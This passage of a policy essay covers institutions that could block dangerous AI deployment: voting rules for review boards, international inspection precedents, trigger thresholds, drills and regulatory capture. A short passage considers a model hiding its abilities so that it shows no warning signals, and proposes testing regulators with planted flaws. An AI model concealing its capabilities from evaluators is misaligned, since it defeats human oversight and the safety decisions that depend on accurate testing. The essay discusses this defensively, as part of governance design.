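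These figures are so good partly because the members' errors are independent. Suppose instead that in one case out of five they all rely on the same evidence and reach the same verdict, which is still wrong 10% of the time. In the other four cases they judge independently, as before.

| Votes needed to release | Dangerous system gets out, independent errors | Safe system blocked, independent errors | Dangerous system gets out, some shared errors | Safe system blocked, some shared errors |
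|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 35% | 2.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 2.0% | 35% |

A modest amount of shared error makes a board that requires unanimity 2,000 times more likely to approve a dangerous system. Requiring five votes instead of four then barely reduces that risk, but the board blocks about four times as many safe systems.

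The best rule depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose one system in 100 is dangerous, blocking a safe one costs $10 billion and releasing a dangerous one costs $10 trillion. If voters share some errors, the expected cost of mistakes is about $2.9 billion per system under a four-vote rule, $3.0 billion under a three-vote rule and $5.4 billion under unanimity. If a dangerous release would cost 100 times as much, requiring a fourth vote saves about $64 billion per system, and requiring a fifth saves only about $1 billion more. This supports Hastings-Woodhouse's preference for supermajorities on irreversible steps, but gives little reason to require unanimity.

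Adding members does not help much either. A board of 101 people who all believed the same flawed test would still release a dangerous system 2% of the time. Giving the members different evidence would be more useful. One member could commission new tests while another questioned the outside evaluators, and each could write down a verdict before the board discussed the case.

If the law requires four votes and one of the five seats is vacant, all four remaining members must agree, and the board will block about 34% of safe systems even if their errors are independent. A president could leave a seat empty to obstruct the project, or fill several at once with allies. The calculation includes only honest mistakes, but members who owe their jobs to the same person may also share a motive to vote the same way.

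### Designs for an international body

A national board cannot bind another country. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible international bodies. A commission could build scientific agreement about risks, a governance organisation could set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership could spread access to AI, and a joint project could do safety research. Only the governance organisation would directly affect whether someone may deploy a system.

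Robert Trager and colleagues developed that idea in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). The organisation they proposed would certify countries and leave each country to regulate its own companies. Members could refuse imports that depended on AI from an uncertified country and stop selling that country specialised chips. Countries would therefore have a commercial reason to regulate properly, and foreign inspectors would not have to search their companies.

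The most centralised proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis set out in 2023. It would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, drafted a treaty that makes no exception for such an institution. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

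The existing bodies are much weaker. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel, which examined the July break-ins, cannot order anyone to do anything. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, a response to Amodei, proposes giving a wider body the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

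| Design | What it could do about a dangerous system | Who would belong | How it would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance organisation (Ho and colleagues) | Set standards for governments to apply | Willing states | Possibly by monitoring compliance |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Withdraw a country's certificate, so that others restrict trade | States that meet the standard | Audits of national regulation |
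| MAGIC | Decline to build or deploy it, while members ban rival projects | States that sign | Monitoring of large-scale computing |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Prohibit the training | A coalition led by the US and China | Registered data centres, tracked chips and inspections |
| UN panel | Publish a warning | Experts, not states | No inspections |
| Toda's proposal | Certify or restrict it | UN members, with regional bodies | New methods based on arms control |

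An agreement among more countries would have more legitimacy, because a catastrophe would harm people everywhere. But a few developers in the United States and China build nearly all the most capable models, so an agreement between only those two countries would cover most of the immediate danger. The Center for American Progress urged them to use their September 2026 talks to discuss loss of control and a slower pace of AI development, though it did not expect a treaty. The two governments then set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. IFP wants them to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify an agreement.

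Each side has reason to distrust the other's terms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Amodei wants to negotiate while keeping the export controls that help the United States stay ahead. Those controls may give American negotiators something to offer, but only if they are willing to relax them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that American policy has been too unpredictable and protectionist to make cooperation easy.

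Even willing governments would have to verify each other's actions. Large training runs are fairly easy to find for now. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice, so a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 of them for 100 days. A data centre of that size needs its own large power supply and is hard to conceal. However, the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, about 1,300 chips would be enough after three years, and inspectors might easily miss them. Inspectors also cannot tell from counting chips what a company lets a finished model do.

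Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that a US Energy Department laboratory develop verification methods, including chips with built-in controls. The laboratory could do this outside the secret project and with other countries, since the methods are much less sensitive than the models.

### How international inspection has worked

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. Countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it to check that none is missing. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre and reported nothing wrong, while Iraq worked on a bomb partly in undeclared buildings at the same site. Governments responded in 1997 with an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, but each country chooses whether to sign it. An AI inspectorate limited to declared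 data centres could similarly miss AI development at undeclared ones.

In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that its measurements did not match North Korea's account of its plutonium, but it could not stop the country from building a bomb. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Diplomats had more than 13 years to act after the agency found the discrepancy. AI is improving too fast for such a delay, so an AI inspectorate would need penalties that start within weeks.

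The IAEA's board can find a country in breach by majority vote, but it relies on the UN Security Council for serious penalties, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto those. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could block any serious penalty against themselves.

Inspection has still achieved a good deal. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, yet only nine have them today. Alliances, sanctions and the difficulty of making bomb material also helped. Part of that difficulty is missing with AI, because a trained model can be copied like any other computer file.

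Certification has a more encouraging precedent in the Financial Action Task Force, which judges how well countries combat money laundering. It has no inspectors with a right of entry and cannot fine anyone, but banks and investors watch its public "grey list" of countries with weak controls. In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that a listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of its yearly output on average. This gives countries a strong incentive to improve their controls, and listing them does not require a vote in the Security Council.

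The Task Force's grey list works best on countries that need foreign money. The Task Force found in 2016 that the United States failed its standard on identifying who really owns companies, but never put it on the list. Trager and colleagues' scheme would face this difficulty more severely, because withdrawing certification from the United States or China would mean cutting off a main supplier of AI or a huge market for other goods and services. The scheme could probably keep a third country from becoming a refuge for reckless developers, but the United States and China would first have to agree on their own conduct.

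The nearest precedent for the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) is an international authority that the United States proposed in 1946 to own or control all dangerous nuclear work. No country would have been able to veto punishments. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither would go first, and the plan failed. The leading AI power would face the same choice about whether to go first, by handing its models to the consortium.

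### The danger of a single decision-maker

If governments did agree to one project, its leaders would control the most powerful technology in the world, and no rival could resist them if they misused it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why this danger would be new. Someone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. A leader whose AI systems could do those people's work, and were loyal only to that leader, would need far fewer people.

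Supporters of centralisation can reply that a handful of companies already hold this power, with less public supervision. Hastings-Woodhouse makes that point but mostly leaves the problem outside the paper's scope. The proposed board could block a model as technically unsafe, while others would decide whether to use a safe model for strategic purposes. This division keeps the board from becoming too powerful, but it would not restrain a president who wants to use a well-tested, obedient system against political opponents.

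The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how easily experts can lose influence over such a decision. In 1945, four physicists advised the committee that considered whether to use the bomb, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. Other scientists on the project objected to using the bomb against Japan but did not change the outcome.

Several projects could check one another, but they would bring back both the race and the unilateralist's curse. Whether that is worse than relying on a single project depends on whether accidents or abuse of power are more likely, and no estimate of either is reliable enough to tell.

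Much of the conflict comes from giving one body the power both to refuse dangerous systems and to own the permitted ones, but these powers can be separated. An international certifier that had no models and employed no developers could still do damage by blocking a useful system or favouring one country's companies, but it could not use a model to take over a government. Several developers could keep working under its rules, and a supermajority of its members could approve irreversible steps such as publishing the weights of a new kind of model. A government that created a single national project could apply the same principle by requiring a court or a committee of Congress to approve any use of the system against the country's own citizens. It could also give that court or committee its own technical staff to check how the system is actually used.

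## Building the institutions before the hardest cases arrive

Most of the bodies that could block the deployment of a dangerous AI system do not exist yet, and their founders have to choose how early to start. The British scholar David Collingridge explained why that choice is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee which changes it will need. By the time they know, the economy depends on it and change is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Tarring the roads solved that problem, but nobody could then have predicted the larger effects of cars confidently enough to regulate them.

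The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, proposed in April 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. Amodei describes a similar problem inside Anthropic. He thinks that if the company fixes a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that matter little will probably take up 95% of the effort, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its list in weeks, but Congress can take years to amend a law.

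Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, this suggests starting early on building the capacity to make decisions, and leaving the detailed rules until later. Trained staff, secure access to models and a procedure for appeals are useful against almost any danger, whereas a list of forbidden abilities may be out of date within a year.

### How much changes while a body gets ready

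If time horizons double every d months, they grow over t months by a factor of

2^(t/d).

If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues found, they would double five times during the 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act draft, a 32-fold increase. A 27-hour horizon would grow to 864 hours, about five months of full-time work for one person.

The 18 months have not started. When the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs published an outline of the bill on 19 November, the sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text. If Congress took a year to pass the bill, horizons would grow about 320-fold before most of the rules applied. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders much earlier, but would not yet have the routine tests that help show when one is needed.

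These figures depend on the trend continuing. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's estimates to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in the 3.6-month figure would put growth over 18 months between 23-fold and 47-fold. If progress slowed to METR's earlier estimate of one doubling every 196 days, growth would still be about sevenfold.

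How much extra ability a 32-fold increase represents, however, depends on the starting point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose more steadily with each multiple of task length, but nobody knows whether that will hold for tasks lasting months.

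Eighteen months is not slow by the standards of earlier bodies:

| Body | Starting point | First result | Time taken | Growth in time horizons over the same period, at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government announces the taskforce it grew out of, April 2023 | Publishes its first model tests, May 2024 | 13 months | 12-fold |
| US National Institutes of Health, on genetic engineering | Scientists agree on principles at Asilomar, February 1975 | Issues safety guidelines, June 1976 | 16 months | 22-fold |
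| US Atomic Energy Commission | Congress opens nuclear power to private companies, August 1954 | Issues its first construction permits for large private reactors, May 1956 | 20 months | 47-fold |

The Atomic Energy Commission took 20 months even though it had overseen reactors since 1947 and employed many of the country's experts. The British institute took 13 months, but only to produce evidence, since it still can't approve or refuse a model. A new AI regulator would have to produce evidence and make binding decisions. If it could do half of its preparation before the law passed, it would start after 9 months instead of 18, and horizons would grow about sixfold in the meantime instead of 32-fold.

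### Rehearsing on easier cases

An institution can practise making deployment decisions on models that are unlikely to do much harm. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, which it released in stages from February 2019 because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news and spam. It published the smallest of four versions first, gave outside researchers early access to study misuse, and released each larger version after watching how people used the previous one.

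In August, two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained and published their own copy of the largest version using about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 gave little protection, since a copy appeared after six months and the feared surge of fake news did not come. It was more useful as practice for the company, which worked out how to involve outside researchers and offered GPT-2's successor as a hosted service without publishing the weights. But critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and a false alarm can make people less likely to believe the next warning.

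A new decision body could avoid that drawback by announcing a rehearsal. It could run the full procedure on a model that everyone expects to pass, publish how long each step took and what went wrong, and let the developer release the model on schedule whatever the result.

### Starting by agreement

Biologists offer the most encouraging precedent for acting before a law exists. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that riskier experiments should require stricter containment, including the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

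The National Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke them. In 1981 it took grants away from Martin Cline, a researcher who had tried gene therapy on two patients without permission. As experiments continued without causing illness, the agency relaxed the rules. Congress debated binding laws in 1977 but passed none.

The Asilomar agreement held partly because most of the researchers depended on public grants and a pause only delayed their work. AI developers have private money and would lose customers if they paused. The guidelines did not bind private companies, although many followed them. Asilomar therefore supports the claim that experts can write workable rules early and loosen them later more strongly than the claim that competing companies will obey those rules.

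Banking supervisors faced a problem closer to the one AI poses. In June 1974 a German bank, Herstatt, failed in the middle of currency trades with banks abroad. Central bankers from the leading economies responded by setting up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which has no legal power over any bank. Within a year its members had agreed who should supervise a bank's foreign branches. In 1988 they agreed that large international banks should hold capital, a cushion against losses, equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. More than 100 countries eventually adopted this standard into law, but the committee had taken nearly 14 years to agree on it, its most important rule.

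Banks also learned to satisfy the rule without becoming safer. From 2004 a revised agreement let large banks calculate the risk weights with their own models. British regulators approved Northern Rock's models in June 2007, and the bank raised its dividend because it now needed less capital. In September it suffered the first run on a British bank in more than a century.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) draws on a later fix in the current Basel rules, under which a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. An AI regulator could apply the same floor to developers' risk estimates. If a developer put a model's risk at 0.1% and the standard method gave 1%, the developer would have to plan for at least 0.725%.

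Mehta also wants AI companies to begin with voluntary reports on the systems they use internally, so that legislators can later adopt a tested format. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar sequence, in which a company publishes who can stop its systems, then signs a contract that gives an outsider that power, and later a law makes the arrangement compulsory. They point out that before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks supervised one another through a clearing house, which examined members when rumours spread and could expel those that failed. But they accept that a contract is least reliable when it matters most, because a developer facing a costly stop may withdraw.

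The United States has begun to try something similar. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Congress has passed no law to back the deadline.

### Powers that wait for a trigger

Legislators who think strict rules are premature can pass them now and have them take effect only if a specified event occurs. Stock exchanges have used such triggers since 1988, when American exchanges agreed to stop trading for an hour if the Dow Jones index fell by 250 points (then about 12%) in a day. By October 1997 share prices had risen so much that a fall of 350 points, the revised limit, was less than 5%. The exchanges stopped trading that month, which many observers thought needless, and soon switched to percentages. The percentage rule halted trading on four days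 in March 2020, during the panic over Covid-19.

China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it introduced trading halts for stock market falls of 5% and 7%. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, the market closed early on two of the first four days, and officials abandoned the rule.

AI triggers could fail in the same two ways. A limit of 10^26 training operations covers weaker models each year as training becomes more efficient, much as 350 points came to mean a smaller fall. And a developer approaching a limit may rush to release a model before the limit applies. Mehta proposes setting the normal level of safeguards by how fast capabilities have risen across the industry in recent weeks or quarters, which no developer can change quickly. A dangerous result on a test named in advance would tighten controls immediately.

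A trigger can also come too late. Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, officials could block a model only when a disaster was imminent, and by then a new agency would have no time to hire staff. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would change the draft. Hashim worries that passing a weak law now would prevent a stronger one later. That risk would be smaller if the law let states pass stricter rules and specified which event would trigger its next stage.

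Binding limits can take effect when enough developers agree to them, instead of when AI reaches a certain level of danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops on training and release should begin only once a set number of developers have signed up, so that no developer has to stop alone. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, took effect only after ratification by at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals.

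### From disclosure to strict control

Amodei compares only today's most powerful models to aircraft. He thinks later models may, perhaps quite soon, threaten humanity as a whole and be more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. Regulators approve an aircraft's design and then let airlines fly it, but governments control who may possess nuclear material. American rules require some of the strictest protection, including armed guards, for sites that hold at least 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form.

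Extending Amodei's distinction gives a ladder of controls, with a signal for each step:

| Stage | What the developer must do | Signal for moving a system to this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety plans and report incidents | It is a frontier model |
| Outside testing | Let independent testers examine it before wide internal use | Its dangerous skills rise sharply, or a similar model harms outsiders |
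| Approval, as for aircraft | Wait for permission for each stated use | Testers cannot rule out catastrophic damage if its safeguards fail |
| Strict control, as for nuclear material | Keep the weights at guarded, licensed sites and get permission to train, copy or run it | One failure could be beyond recovery, and no tested safeguard reliably prevents it |

By these signals, GPT-6 Astra reached the approval stage in September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed its "Critical" rating, while American law was still mostly at the disclosure stage. Amodei thinks it is too early for nuclear-style controls because nobody yet knows exactly which dangers they should address. That is a fair reason to wait on detailed rules. But guarded sites and secure computers would take longer to prepare than anything else in these stages, and a government could start on them before deciding which models will need them.

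The time needed for preparation also determines where to put the trigger. Let K be the ability at which a system becomes too dangerous without stricter control, and T the number of months between the signal and working controls. The trigger should be no higher than

K / 2^(T/d).

Suppose the danger begins when a model can complete attacks that would take an expert 1,000 hours, and the length of attack that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. A body that needs nine months to act must set its trigger at about 180 hours. One that needs a single month can set it at about 820 hours, which spares roughly eight months' worth of models that the slower body would have to restrict. Preparation therefore benefits developers as well as the public. The trigger also needs a margin for measurement error. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift horizons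 by a factor of 2.3 either way. Allowing for that would lower the 820-hour trigger to about 360 hours.

The ladder depends on seeing the signals in time, and a model that hides its abilities might show none. A regulator could therefore treat failures in its own tests as a signal. If testers missed too many flaws planted in practice models, new systems would move up a stage until the tests improved. Systems should also be able to move down, as recombinant DNA experiments did, for example after defenders have repaired the software that a model could attack.

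### Hiring and drills before the emergency

Finding people takes up much of the waiting time. A top-secret clearance in the United States has recently taken around eight months on average. Over that period, AI time horizons would grow almost fivefold. A government could give specialists clearances before it needs them and pay them to train together for a few weeks a year.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which takes over failed American banks, let its staff shrink to fewer than 5,000 in the quiet years before 2008 and then had to rebuild it during the crisis. It brought back retired employees to handle the failures and had nearly doubled its staff by the end of 2010. Keeping 50 AI specialists ready at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year. If a three-month delay to a major system costs $10 billion, as in the earlier example, the specialists would cover their annual cost by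 shortening one review by five hours.

People who have never carried out a stop may also fail at it simply because someone can't be reached. If a shutdown needs five people in turn, and each is reachable 90% of the time, it will work only 59% of the time. Giving each person an equally reachable deputy raises the figure to 95%. A drill would reveal the weakness in an afternoon. Mehta proposes running exercises based on events such as an attempt to steal one of a developer's internal agents, and measuring how long staff take to recognise the problem and how many of the agreed protections they put in place.

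A drill is useful only if someone acts on the results. In July 2004 American officials spent five days on an exercise in which an imaginary hurricane, Pam, flooded New Orleans. The exercise led to some improvements in planning, but officials had not finished the work when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. An AI body could treat each fault found in a drill like a safety incident, making a named person responsible for fixing it and setting a date to repeat the exercise.

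### Publishing two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to publish two figures for each new generation of its systems. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents the team set in advance. The reviewers would report what the system can now do, what nobody should trust it with and what they still cannot explain.

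Checking does not have to be faster than building, and the paper does not treat the point where the two are equal as a danger line. What matters more is "review debt", the unanswered questions about one system that a developer carries into the next. Suppose a developer finishes a model every three months and one team needs four months to review each:

| Model | Ready in month | Review finished in month | Delay | Newer models finished by then |
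|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 7 | 4 months | 1 |
| Fourth | 12 | 19 | 7 months | 2 |
| Eighth | 24 | 35 | 11 months | 3 |

Hiring a second team would keep the delay at four months but would not bring it below three, so every verdict would still arrive after the next model was ready. To fix that, reviewers would have to start during training, or the developer would have to wait. If the developer trained several models at once, the two clocks alone would not show the backlog, so the developer should also publish the date it finished each model.

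Each company would announce in advance what reviewers must complete before its next major step. It could start publishing these requirements immediately without slowing down or revealing technical secrets. A binding rule to pause until reviews are finished would have to wait for an agreement or a law, because the first company to accept such a rule would be at a disadvantage.

Both clocks are easy to manipulate. A developer could start the building clock late, or shorten the check by asking reviewers fewer questions. The UK AI Security Institute's four days with GPT-6.2 Astra would score very well on this scale. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that an independent supervisor keep the clocks and publish any change to its counting method. They also suggest recording the time between a warning sign and someone understanding it. In the case of OpenAI's agents, this took about two months,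 during which time horizons grow by nearly half.

### Setting dates for review

Early rules will contain mistakes, so legislators often make them expire unless someone renews them. Mehta recommends this to stop a hostile government from inheriting powers that a trusted one created. But good rules may also lapse by accident. The American programme that protected chemical plants from terrorists expired in July 2023, and its inspectors immediately lost their authority, because one senator objected to an extension that the House of Representatives had passed by 409 votes to 1.

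Emergency powers over a particular company should expire unless renewed, so that inaction favours the company's freedom. A basic duty to have models tested should stay in force while legislators review it. Yearly reviews may be too rare, since the length of tasks AI models can complete now grows about tenfold in a year. A law could require a review after every two measured doublings of that length, and at least once a year if progress slows. At the current rate, two doublings take about seven months.

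### How early bodies fail

A young body depends on the industry for staff and information, which makes capture likely. The Atomic Energy Commission regulated nuclear power but also had to promote it. In 1956 its safety advisers said they lacked the information to be sure that a reactor planned near Detroit could operate there without endangering the public. The commission allowed construction anyway, reasoning that the questions could wait until the company applied to run the plant. By then the company had built an expensive reactor, which made refusal much harder. Part of the fuel melted in 1966, though nobody outside the plant was hurt. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. An AI body should likewise have no duty to promote the industry, and Mehta would add a waiting period before its officials could join a developer.

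Reviewers who see hundreds of safe systems may also begin to approve everything. The American court that authorises surveillance of suspected foreign agents refused only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 requests between 1979 and 2012. Its presiding judge pointed out that over three months in 2013, the government substantially changed or withdrew about a quarter of its requests after the court questioned them. That share is a better measure of scrutiny than the number of refusals, but it doesn't show whether the court asked the right questions. In 2019 an official inquiry found 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, all of which the court had approved. An AI body could test its reviewers by secretly adding a deliberately flawed safety case to their queue a few times a year.

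Officials may also abuse the information they collect. Mehta warns that a government could use safety reports to monitor companies' secrets, demand hidden access to their systems or punish a political opponent, and that a voluntary reporting scheme makes this easier because the government already receives the data. Mehta's remedies include penalizing the use of reports for anything but safety, and keeping model weights and users' data out of them. These limits should be in place from the first report, since a later government would have little reason to add them.

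The opposite failure is to have a power and never use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the most severe. The bank collapsed over a weekend in March 2023. Withdrawing a big bank's licence could start a panic, and shutting down a model that hospitals rely on would be similarly hard. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend graduated powers, from questions to warnings to orders, like those of bank supervisors, who use the mild ones constantly. They would also require the supervisor to record each decision not to act and have someone review it. A regulator that had to explain every few months why it was still only sending letters would find it harder to let its warnings go unheeded.
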